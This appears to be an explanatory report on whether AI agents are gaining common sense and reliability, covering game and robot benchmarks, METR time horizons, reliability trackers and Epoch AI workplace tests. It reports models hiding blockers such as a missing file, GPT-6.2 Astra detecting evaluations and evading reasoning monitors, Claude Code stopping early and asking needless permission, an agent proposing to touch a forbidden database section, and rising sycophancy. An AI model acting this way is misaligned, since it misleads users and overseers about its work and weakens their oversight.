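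Epoch AI has since written a guide with a specific deck and step-by-step instructions, and reports that it had a larger effect. Agents were evidently better at following precise instructions than at applying advice.

The results have changed a great deal since July. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, frontier models since GPT-6 Astra have scored above the median person on average and have occasionally matched the best person. The human scores come from 13 people with varying experience of the game, who could practise for up to 60 paid hours under conditions close to the agents'.

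GPT-6 Astra's first results relied on a card that avoids much of the game's fatigue and travel. The best human player had also exploited the card, while earlier models had used it without taking full advantage of it. Finding the trick was sensible, but Epoch AI wanted to measure more than one trick, so it banned the card. GPT-6 Astra's published score comes from games without it.

Newer models also learn more from practice. Epoch AI measures this by comparing agents that get ten playthroughs with agents that get two. In July, the extra practice made no difference or lowered the score. By October, it helped Claude Opus 5.5 complete five more objectives in one setting, and helped other frontier models complete two or three more. Practice now helps newer models about as much as the first expert guide helped older ones.

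Epoch AI switched from averaging the last playthroughs to taking the better of the final two, so older and newer scores aren't always comparable. The harness also affects scores. Compressing the history earlier raised GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points, or nearly three objectives, but lowered Fable 5's by 11.9. In September, Epoch AI added a version with several cooperating agents because it had seen models still trying the same strategies repeatedly.

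### Passing the butter

An office is less predictable than a game because the people in it may walk away. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), a test from Andon Labs, examined whether models could direct a small wheeled robot to deliver butter. The model chose actions such as driving, turning, taking a photo and sending a message, and the robot's software controlled the motors. Three people did the same tasks with the same tools, without knowing the tasks or the building in advance.

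The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40% of its attempts, and the people averaged 95%. The table gives success rates for each task.

| Task | Average of six models | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the packages | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which package holds the butter | 43% | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the customer has moved, and ask where they are | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the customer has taken the butter | 10% | 20% | 67% |
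| Plan a long route in short stages | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| Do the whole delivery | 27% | 40% | 100% |

The third and fourth tasks come closest to testing everyday common sense. A delivery isn't finished until someone has taken the butter, but Grok 4 left for its charging dock six seconds after announcing its arrival. Each model had only five attempts per task, so the exact percentages mean little, but no model passed the third task in any attempt.

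Success on the route task can be misleading. Models kept choosing points in a straight line to the kitchen, ignoring the walls. After enough failed attempts, the robot sometimes drifted around the corner by accident and got there. Sharrock and colleagues therefore attribute Claude Opus 4.1's 60% success rate to luck.

More recent robot tests have used mechanical arms instead. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) found that nine frontier models could control real robot arms, but not precisely or efficiently enough to finish tasks within a practical number of actions.

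*AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang et al., 2026) directly measured how well a model recovers from its failed actions. GPT-6 Astra controlled robots on 12 benchmarks, and in most of them it stated the purpose of each action as it acted. It later corrected 57.7% of its failed actions, for example by grasping a dropped object again. Attempts with one or two failed actions still succeeded 40.3% of the time, compared with 75.1% for attempts with none.

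That is real recovery, but an easy kind, since trying again is usually the right response to a slipped grip. Du and colleagues also report that only 0.2% of failures involved the wrong object, category or order. This figure includes only actions that contradicted the model's own stated purpose, so a foolish purpose carried out well would not be counted. Neither study repeats the social tasks in Butter-Bench, so they don't show whether a current model would wait for someone to take the butter.

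### Could it just be poor eyesight?

Battleday and colleagues argue that ARC-AGI-3 tests discovery and vision together. To see how much vision matters, they rewrote five of its public games as text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the original test, completed every level of all five. It averaged 29 steps per level, compared with 47 for people, although the medians were almost equal.

This result is striking, but the experiment did more than remove the pictures. The rewriting also removed some of the spatial logic, and public ARC-AGI-3 games are easier than the private ones. Battleday and colleagues' harness preserved Gemini's reasoning between moves too, which, as we have seen, helped OpenAI's models a lot. The experiment can't show how much of Gemini's improvement came from removing the pictures and how much came from preserving its reasoning.

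The ARC Prize Foundation takes the opposite view, that perception doesn't limit frontier models on its test. It cites Opus 4.6, which went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a version of one game when a harness supplied a handcrafted strategy, so the model could evidently perceive that game well enough to win it. But on another game it scored 0.0% with and without the same harness, and poor perception remains a possible cause there. In cd82, at least, Opus 4.7 saw both the rotation and the paint, so poor perception can't explain why it never combined them.

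Poor vision also can't explain much of the failure in Earthborne Rangers, because the game consists almost entirely of text on cards. In Butter-Bench, the robot clearly needed spatial skill to follow the route and to find the customer's usual spot before it could notice that nobody was there, but it didn't need that skill to wait for a reply. An unfamiliar interface is an even weaker explanation, because Sharrock and colleagues designed theirs to suit models, and the human participants had to adapt to it.

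Vision and memory therefore account for part of the early gap on ARC-AGI-3, perhaps a large part. But if poor vision and lost reasoning lowered the scores in early 2026, then part of the rise to 100% came from improvements in vision and memory, and the rise overstates the gain in common sense.

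## Are agents becoming more reliable as well as more capable?

Most of the results so far come from a single attempt at a task or an average over a few. They show what agents can do, but someone who leaves an agent alone with a long job also needs to know how reliably it will finish. Common sense should improve reliability, because an agent that notices and corrects its mistakes will succeed more consistently than one that needs every step to go right.

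### How long a task can an agent complete?

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the evaluation group METR proposed the best-known measure of progress on long tasks, the 50% time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The agent is typically several times faster than the expert on the tasks it completes.

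METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. The model then attempts each task six times, a program scores the results, and METR fits a logistic curve to them:

P(t) = 1 ÷ [1 + (t/T)^β]

Here P(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, T is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR also reports an 80% horizon, the task length at which P(t) is 80%.

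GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) puts Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about twelve. In METR's original data, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In the data from 2023 onwards, it doubled faster, about every 129 days, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The faster rate would multiply the horizon by 7.1 in a year, compared with 3.3 at the earlier rate.

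The individual values have become very uncertain because few of METR's tasks are hard enough for the newest models. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and used estimates for the rest. In May 2026, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that figures above 16 hours are unreliable.

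The estimated growth rate of time horizons is more robust than the estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons rose by 28–47% when the analysis accounted for people who had tried a task and failed.

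Increasing the time horizon by the same multiple doesn't necessarily require the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 models. For the models, tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than tasks that take 2 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes the difficulty rose steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

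METR's newest update is Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were weaker at work that calls for judgement than at coding. METR's staff considered none of the new AI evaluations that the models designed useful.

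### Why a longer horizon need not mean better judgement

Most of METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. METR acknowledges that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when it judges their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

Agents also skip much of the trial and error that makes these tasks long for people. They often write a program in one go where a person would revise it many times, so a model can complete a five-hour task without having to recover from a mistake. Some successes also aren't genuine. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had counted as successes.

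Horizons seem to be far shorter in ordinary work than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs inside those companies. For comparison, Naam converted scores on Epoch AI's combined benchmark index into METR-style horizons, which gave the best models of September 2026 an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times the estimate for work inside OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the estimate for Google (about 9 minutes). When Naam compared the same models, the gap shrank to 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google.

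Some of this gap may come from requests that nobody could fulfil, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Its 80% horizon could then be very short even if its judgement were excellent.

### If failure were equally likely at every moment

The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested a simple model of why success falls with length. Suppose an agent has the same small chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human working time, and that one failure ruins the attempt. Its chance of getting through then shrinks by the same proportion every minute. Since that chance is one half when t = T,

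P(t) = 2^(−t/T)

The longest task on which the agent reaches a success rate p is therefore

t = T × log₂(1/p)

For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, this gives:

| Success rate required | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours |
| 90% | 1.5 hours |
| 99% | 8.7 minutes |
| 99.9% | 52 seconds |

A 6.7% risk of failure per hour would produce these numbers. A company that can accept one failure in five could give this agent a morning's work, but if it can accept only one in a hundred, it would have to limit the agent to less than nine minutes of work.

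On this model, all the horizons grow at the same rate, so the 99% horizon doubles whenever the 50% horizon does and stays about 70 times shorter. METR's finding that its 50% and 80% horizons follow very similar trends is consistent with this. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because that would take many more very short tasks and the result would depend heavily on the method. For example, if the 50% horizon is ten hours and the 80% horizon is 3.2 hours, this model gives a 99% horizon of 8.7 minutes, while a logistic curve gives 14 minutes.

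The time horizon also can't separate prediction (a), that newer agents get stuck less often, from prediction (b), that they recover more often. In practice, an agent fails when it makes a serious mistake and doesn't recover from it. If it makes m serious mistakes per hour and recovers from a share r of them, then

T = ln 2 ÷ [m × (1 − r)]

An agent that makes a serious mistake every 7.2 hours and recovers from half of them has a time horizon of ten hours. Its successor could reach 20 hours either by making mistakes half as often or by making just as many and recovering from three-quarters of them, and METR's curve would look the same in both cases.

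### Five explanations for failure on long tasks

A researcher with experience at METR discusses Ord's idea in *5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks*, a short essay written in a hurry. The table lists the essay's five explanations and what each would imply about recovery.

| Long tasks are harder for models because they | If so, then |
|---|---|
| require judgement or taste | the agent may see nothing wrong with poor work, so it has no reason to change course |
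| require specialist knowledge | the agent may notice that it is failing and still not know what else to try |
| take more steps, each with a small chance of failure | the agent seldom recovers from a slip, or slips wouldn't ruin the attempt |
| take the model beyond what it trained on and fill its history with its own errors | recovery gets harder as the task goes on |
| require the agent to manage its time and resources | the agent could recover, but it stays with a failing approach for too long |

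According to the essay, random slips are part of the explanation, but the fitted failure rate falls as a task goes on, whereas it would stay level if the risk were constant. Self-conditioning, in which a model's past errors lead to more errors, should raise the rate, so a simple version of that explanation doesn't fit either. The essay also notes that models have different time horizons in different fields, which constant risk can't explain by itself.

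The falling rate doesn't show that agents recover, because it can fall even if they never do. Suppose an agent makes 80 attempts, 40 at easy tasks that it never fails and 40 at hard ones, where half of the remaining attempts fail each hour. In the first hour, 20 of the 80 attempts fail, or 25%. In the second, 10 of the remaining 60 fail (17%), and in the third, 5 of 50 (10%). The rate falls because attempts at hard tasks drop out, not because the agent gets better.

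METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that something like this happens. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the model succeeded in all six attempts on about a third, failed all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the risk of failure had been the same on every task, fewer than 7% of the tasks, rather than about two-thirds, would have ended the same way all six times. Another attempt will therefore rarely help a model that has failed the same task six times out of six.

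Fithian's curve is also hard to reconcile with constant risk, under which an agent that fails 2% of two-minute tasks should fail about 26% of 30-minute ones. Fithian found the two almost equally difficult for the models. Ord's formula is therefore useful as a warning about how quickly a horizon shrinks when someone needs high reliability, but it describes poorly how agents fail.

A lack of specialist knowledge could make a model fail the same task every time. According to the essay, this is relatively unlikely for METR's tasks, because the models seem to know the relevant fields well. Poor management of time and resources, the explanation closest to a lack of common sense, could have the same effect if the model picks the same bad approach on every attempt and never drops it. The essay says that models often persist with a failing approach and misjudge how long their own actions take, but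 it gives no figures for how often this happens. It calls for experiments to distinguish the five explanations.

### Making the same task longer

METR's long tasks differ from its short ones in more than length. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, tried to isolate length with HORIZON, a benchmark that extends simple tasks step by step. They define a task's length as the fewest useful actions that could complete it. For example, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes eight actions. An agent that spends 50 actions on this because it keeps failing at one of them is still working on a short task.

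HORIZON lengthens a task either by inserting steps that the agent can't skip, such as another permission check before it changes a file, or by joining several tasks together. For example, a robot that has stacked cubes might then have to line up spheres without knocking the cubes over. Wang and colleagues collected more than 3,100 attempts by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models at tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot.

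Success usually held steady or declined slowly at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came after very few extensions for website tasks, and later for operating system and database tasks. The robot did much worse after even small extensions.

A constant risk of failure per subtask wouldn't produce such a sharp drop. If an agent completed each subtask 90% of the time, its success rate would go from 90% to 81%, 73% and 66%, falling by less with each added subtask. In HORIZON, the risk per subtask seems to rise as the task gets longer, whereas the essay on METR's tasks reports a failure rate that falls during an attempt. Both findings can be right. METR's tasks vary a lot, so hopeless attempts can fail early and leave those more likely to succeed, while HORIZON extends tasks of the same kind. Each extension also gives the agent one more thing to keep in mind, so later steps may be harder.

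To find out what went wrong, Wang and colleagues had a language model sort the failures into seven categories. Four of them accounted for 72.5%:

- misreading the environment
- misunderstanding the instructions
- planning badly
- letting an early error spread through later steps

The last of these includes ordinary loops, such as an agent repeating a failed click several times. The other 27.5% consisted of lost records, false assumptions and "catastrophic forgetting", which here means that the agent ignores something still in its context window. One agent had instructions never to touch the payments part of a database, and later proposed deleting an index there.

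These percentages are rough. An attempt can belong to several categories at once, and the check against human labels covered only 40 attempts. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, two experts' labels scored 0.61 against each other, while the language model's labels scored 0.84 against a single expert's. The 72.5% also includes failures caused by vague instructions and leaves out false assumptions, so it doesn't measure poor judgement.

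Wang and colleagues conclude that stronger models alone are unlikely to solve the problem, and they recommend better planning, checking and memory. That may be good advice, but they tested only models of about the same generation, so their results can't show what stronger models would do. The gap between models narrowed sharply on the longest tasks in three of the four settings, but that is bound to happen when all the models fail nearly every task.

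### Solving a task once and solving it every time

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* follows models over time. It runs 15 agents repeatedly on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, and τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. It separates two measures that an average success rate combines. With five attempts per task, pass@5 is the share of tasks the agent solves at least once, and pass^5 is the share it solves all five times.

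Suppose one agent has an 80% chance of solving any task. Its chance of solving a task at least once in five tries (pass@5) is almost 100%, but its chance of solving it all five times (pass^5) is 33%. Another agent always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the rest, so it scores 80% on both measures. Both agents average 80%, but a user could learn which tasks the second one solves and rely on it for those. The tracker shows a substantial gap between the two measures for every model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also inconsistent on Vending-Bench, where it made money in three of five runs.

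For each task, the tracker also calculates

consistency = (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails. Four successes out of five give 0.36. (An earlier version of the formula contained an error that gave 0 to every task without a unanimous result.)

The tracker's overall reliability score combines how consistent agents are, how well they predict their own failures, and how well they withstand disturbances. Safety has a separate score. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy climbed steadily while reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on highly structured tasks and barely at all on open-ended ones.

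The tracker's newest update adds GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All four are noticeably more accurate, but their reliability has improved less. It rose slightly on τ-bench, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 are no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA. The tracker doesn't yet cover Opus 4.8 or anything newer, including the models that did so well on ARC-AGI-3.

Consistency has improved slowly partly because of the formula used to measure it. The least accurate agent on the leaderboard solves 16.7% of its tasks but has a consistency of 0.80 because it fails most of them. An agent that solves 50.3% has the lowest consistency, 0.55. The four agents that solve more than 74% have the four highest consistency scores, between 0.81 and 0.87. A family of models that goes from mostly failing to mostly succeeding will therefore tend to become less consistent before it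 becomes more consistent, and a trend line over the whole period can look almost flat.

The update also fixed two faults in the GAIA test. Agents had been able to find the correct answers in a file or on copies of the test online, and every task with an Excel spreadsheet had failed because a piece of software was missing. Both faults probably made agents look more consistent, since an agent that can look up the answer will tend to get it right every time, and one that can't open the file will always get it wrong. If the older models' scores come from before the fixes, the comparison is somewhat unfair to the newer models.

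Inconsistency isn't always a bad sign, either, since an agent can be consistent by getting stuck in the same loop every time. Smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, which Princeton researchers attribute to larger models having more ways to solve a task. Taking a different route each time makes an agent's results less regular, but it may also get the agent past an obstacle that stopped it before.

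The results on recovery are mixed. When the researchers introduced technical faults, 12 of the 15 agents scored at least 0.95 out of 1 for handling them. Changes in the wording of their instructions disrupted the agents more. The least accurate agent got a perfect score for handling faults, so a high score doesn't mean that an agent can recover when a difficult task goes wrong.

Agents have made less progress in predicting which tasks they will fail. Newer models express confidence that matches their average success rate more closely than older models' did. But their ability to predict which tasks they will solve has improved on only one of the two benchmarks, and in some cases it has got worse. A model that correctly predicts it will fail three tasks in ten, but not which three, can't tell when to stop and try something else.

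## Do newer models fail less, or fail in different ways?

An agent can stop looping without becoming more sensible. It might hand in its first draft, leave out the part that didn't work, or quit, and a program that counts repeated actions would record an improvement in each case. Mollick tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its release and reports in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that it still fell well behind people in parts of many tasks. But its weak spots no longer came down to simple errors or made-up facts, so he found them harder to describe, and they are also harder to count.

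### Handing models a researcher's job

Epoch AI looked for these weak spots by testing models on tasks from its own employees' work. The first round, in October 2026, used six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of new research. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee. It had one attempt at each task, without human help.

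The score is the share of items a model satisfied on a list of what Epoch AI expects from its staff. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, still count that as failure, because Epoch AI would have rejected each of these pieces of work or sent it back for revision. They also warn that 65% doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to doing the job, because the items the models satisfied may have been the easier ones.

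While running a small experiment on other language models, GPT-6 Astra set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. A researcher who saw that many empty results would normally check the set-up first. GPT-6 Astra had noticed the anomaly but drew the wrong inference from it. A loop detector would not have caught this mistake, because the model didn't repeat anything.

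*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a second round, from November, with six models, including the two newest. Epoch AI graded the work by hand. No model met the staff standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level Epoch AI would expect of a contractor when they analysed a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch AI's combined benchmark index.

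The difference between Fable 5.1's October score and Fable 5.2's score can be treated as a month's progress only if the tasks and the grading stayed the same. The gap between the two models in November is more informative, because it shows that models with nearly equal benchmark scores can differ a lot on work that requires judgement.

On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. Relying on a first attempt is almost the opposite of looping. The models didn't revise their work, although the rule of one attempt per task presumably allowed them to redraft before handing it in.

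The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which may help explain why they revised so little. They failed at the first part of our working definition of common sense, which is noticing that an approach isn't working. In the Wikipedia game, models usually did notice, because a list of visited pages made the problem obvious, but they have no such signal when a chart is cluttered. In the October round, Fable 5.1 crammed too much into a graphic despite having many examples of Epoch AI's style, while a human designer produced a simple one.

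This evidence comes from a handful of tasks at one organisation, and another employer might have lower standards. But it fits what METR's staff found when they judged agents' work as a whole, and it suggests that poor judgement can remain common where repetition is no longer the main complaint.

### Obstacles that go unreported

An agent asked to update a budget from a missing sales file could search for the file over and over, tell the user that it's missing, or fill in plausible numbers and hand over a budget that looks finished. Only the endless search counts as a loop, but the invented numbers would probably do the user more harm.

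*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI's two newest models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this problem in a separate section titled "Blocker Deception".

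Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, substantially reduced these omissions. An instruction to report obstacles can't help a model that hasn't noticed any, so in many of these cases GPT-6.2 must have been able to recognise the obstacle but didn't report it. One likely reason is that its training rewarded work for looking complete.

This probably reflects some lack of both common sense and honesty. A sensible employee knows that the boss will need to hear about the missing file, and an honest one reports it even when that makes the work look worse. For judging the trend, the distinction matters less than whether newer models do better or worse. OpenAI compared the new models with their predecessor on the same tests, and the new models did worse on two of them. As in Claudius's shop, people fixed part of the problem by writing their own judgement into the instructions.

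The test results may also be too favourable. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If the model behaves better when it detects signs of a test, it may fail to mention obstacles more often in ordinary use than it did in OpenAI's tests, and the fall in improper actions may be smaller than it looks.

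### When Claude Code began to stop early

In the spring of 2026, some programmers complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had started giving up on difficult work. The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, who leads an AI group at the chipmaker AMD. In April she published an audit of nearly 7,000 sessions.

Laurenzo used a script to detect phrases in which the model tried to stop early, asked for unnecessary permission, or denied responsibility for a problem. It found 173 in the 17 days from 8 March and, by her count, none before. The model also became hastier, with the number of files it read for each one it edited falling from 6.6 to about 2. Laurenzo blamed a cut in how much the model thought before acting.

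Anthropic's explanation, later that month, was that it had made three changes to the product:

- In early March, it lowered the default reasoning effort so that the model would respond faster.
- In late March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. This made the model forgetful and repetitive.
- In mid-April, it added an instruction to write less, which turned out to hurt the quality of the code.

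Anthropic reversed all three changes. Only the lower reasoning effort was in place early enough to explain the stops Laurenzo counted in March, so her diagnosis and Anthropic's account largely agree on this point.

The audit covers one group's work, and a search for set phrases will miss some early stops and flag some sensible ones. Still, the episode is useful because people thought the model was getting worse when much of the cause lay in the settings and software around it. Within a few weeks, one product change made the agent less thorough and another made it repeat itself. We'd expect the repetition from Chen and colleagues' experiments with missing records. A user who compared Claude Code in February and late March could easily have concluded that a new release had lost its common sense.

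It also shows that stopping early and looping aren't two ends of one scale. An agent can do more of both at once.

### How long should an agent persist?

A sensible agent shouldn't always give up after the first failure. The right number of tries depends on how much a failure reveals about the approach. Suppose an approach is sound with probability q, and a sound approach works on any single try with probability s. After n failures in a row, the probability that it is sound is

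q(1 − s)ⁿ ÷ [q(1 − s)ⁿ + 1 − q]

If s is 1, a sound approach always works, so one failure shows the approach is unsound. GLM-5.2's database query was close to this case, because the tool would show the same preview however many times the model ran it. But a robot trying to pick up a slippery object may fail several times even with a good plan. If an approach starts with a 60% chance of being sound (q) and a sound approach works on 30% of tries (s), the chance that it is sound falls to 42% after two failures, 20% after five and 4% after ten.

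Three hypothetical agents that differ only in their patience each attempt 100 tasks with these probabilities. All the numbers are invented. An agent that gives up on its first approach switches to a second, which solves 30% of the remaining tasks. The most patient agent has no steps left for a second approach. A loop here means more than five tries at the same approach.

| The agent gives up after | Attempts with a loop | Tasks solved |
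|---|---|---|
| 10 failures | 50 | 58 |
| 5 failures | 0 | 65 |
| 2 failures | 0 | 51 |

If a developer's old release gives up on an approach after ten failures and its new one after five, the loop rate falls from 50% to zero and the agent solves seven more tasks, which is real progress. If the new release gives up after only two, the loop rate also falls to zero, but the agent solves seven fewer tasks than the old one because it keeps abandoning approaches that would have worked. The recovery rate doesn't distinguish these cases either, since neither new release has any looping attempts to recover from.

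So a falling loop rate can overstate progress or even hide a decline. DeLoop mainly taught Qwen3-8B to quit sooner, which did no harm, but a stronger model with the same habit might fail tasks it could have finished. Opus 4.7, for example, sometimes left Pokémon puzzles when it had everything it needed to solve them.

Other agents instead explore too little, as Gemini 3 Pro Preview did in *OdysseyArena*, so no fixed limit on the number of tries would suit every agent.

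Researchers could measure early stopping more directly than by searching for phrases. They could restart abandoned attempts from the point where the agent gave up and have it continue with the same approach for a while. The share that then succeed would show how often the agent had quit too soon. Publishing this share next to the loop rate would make it much harder for a release to look better only because it quits sooner.

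### Are these failures really new?

The failures at Epoch AI may look new only because older models never got far enough to commit them. For example, a model has to run an experiment before it can misread the results. Hong and colleagues report that when Epoch AI's Anson Ho tried to hand over his own tasks to AI in February 2026, it failed all of them. By October, the leading models satisfied about two-thirds of the grading items on a broader set of tasks. The two sets differ, so this isn't a measured trend, but it would be odd to call the later failures a step backwards.

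GPT-6 Astra's misreading of its experiment also looks more like an old failure on a harder task than a new kind of failure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much older model, made a similar mistake over the late delivery to its vending machine. In both cases, the model's own mistake produced a strange result, and the model blamed something else. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended up writing to the FBI, while GPT-6 Astra finished its report with a wrong conclusion in it.

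Substandard work is not new either. A reader commenting on Hong and colleagues' article pointed to the Remote Labor Index, a test with 240 real freelance projects, of which the best agent automated 2.5% and GPT-5 1.7%. By the reader's account, 45.6% of the failures were work below a professional standard and another 35.7% were incomplete or malformed, so poor quality was already the more common problem among agents that could do almost none of the work.

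The way Epoch AI chooses its tasks also makes the models look worse. It dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 now produces an acceptable chart in one try most of the time, and Epoch AI partly automates that step in its daily work. If an organisation removes tasks once models can do them, only the tasks that models fail will remain. So the finding that no model met the standard on any task is less damning than it sounds, although it is still a fair answer to whether a model could take over the rest of the job.

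In games, the difficulty at which models fail can rise quickly. In *Slay the Spire*, a deck-building strategy game, frontier models went from struggling to win at all to winning more than 90% of runs at the basic difficulty within six months, according to Mantell and Stewart. GPT-6 Astra won 98%. At the hardest difficulty, it won only 17%, and the best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, won 20%, against an estimated 85% for top human players. Results from the hardest difficulty alone might therefore hide how much GPT-6 Astra had improved.

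Models know a lot about *Slay the Spire*, which is nearly ten years old, so Epoch AI also tested them on its 2026 sequel. The sequel's hardest setting is easier than the original's. GPT-6 Astra won 35% of runs at that setting, while top players win about 95%, so knowledge of the old game can't explain all of the progress.

To tell old failures from new ones, researchers need to give old and new models the same test. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested each of 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026, and fitted a trend to the size of each effect. They called a finding expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained by the end of that period.

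| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | inventing references, miscounting letters, abandoning correct answers when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 | trouble following instructions over several turns, inventing names of software packages |
| Persists | 8 | mostly preferences and judgement |
| Strengthened | 3 | judges' preference for their own output, praise that follows the user's preference, uneven choice of random numbers |

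Most of the expired findings concern things that models couldn't do and now can. One of them bears on persistence. Older models often dropped a correct answer when a user objected, and newer ones have largely stopped, so models haven't simply become quicker to give in. (Holding firm against a user's doubts is easier than judging when to drop a failing plan, though, because the model may already know the answer.)

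The findings that strengthened are harder to explain away, because Queen and Zou used the same set-up for every model, so newer models can't have done worse because they had reached harder work. Models' growing preference for their own output also matches what Hong saw at Epoch AI. Some of that preference may be justified if newer models write better than whatever the test compares them with, but at Epoch AI the models preferred their own work even though the human work was better. This is a problem for harnesses that use a second copy of the model as a checker, since the copy is likely to miss the same mistakes. Seymour Cash, the AI chief executive in Anthropic's shop, had this problem.

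GPT-6.2's failure to report obstacles is another case of a newer model doing worse on an unchanged test. So at least some failures of judgement have become more common, and not because the tasks got harder.

Of Queen and Zou's 50 findings, 39 had expired or weakened, including seven of the ten about models as judges, reviewers and raters. This is strong evidence that newer models don't merely swap each old fault for a new one, but it isn't conclusive. Queen and Zou began with faults that researchers had already found, mostly in older models, so their findings can't show whether new faults have appeared since.

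A direct test would start the older model at the point where the newer one went wrong. For example, researchers could give GPT-5 the experiment that GPT-6 Astra had set up and run, with 22% of the answers missing, and ask it to write the report. If GPT-5 also presented the missing answers as a finding, that would suggest it had the same fault but hadn't got far enough in such tasks to show it. If it checked the token limit first, GPT-6 Astra's mistake would be new.
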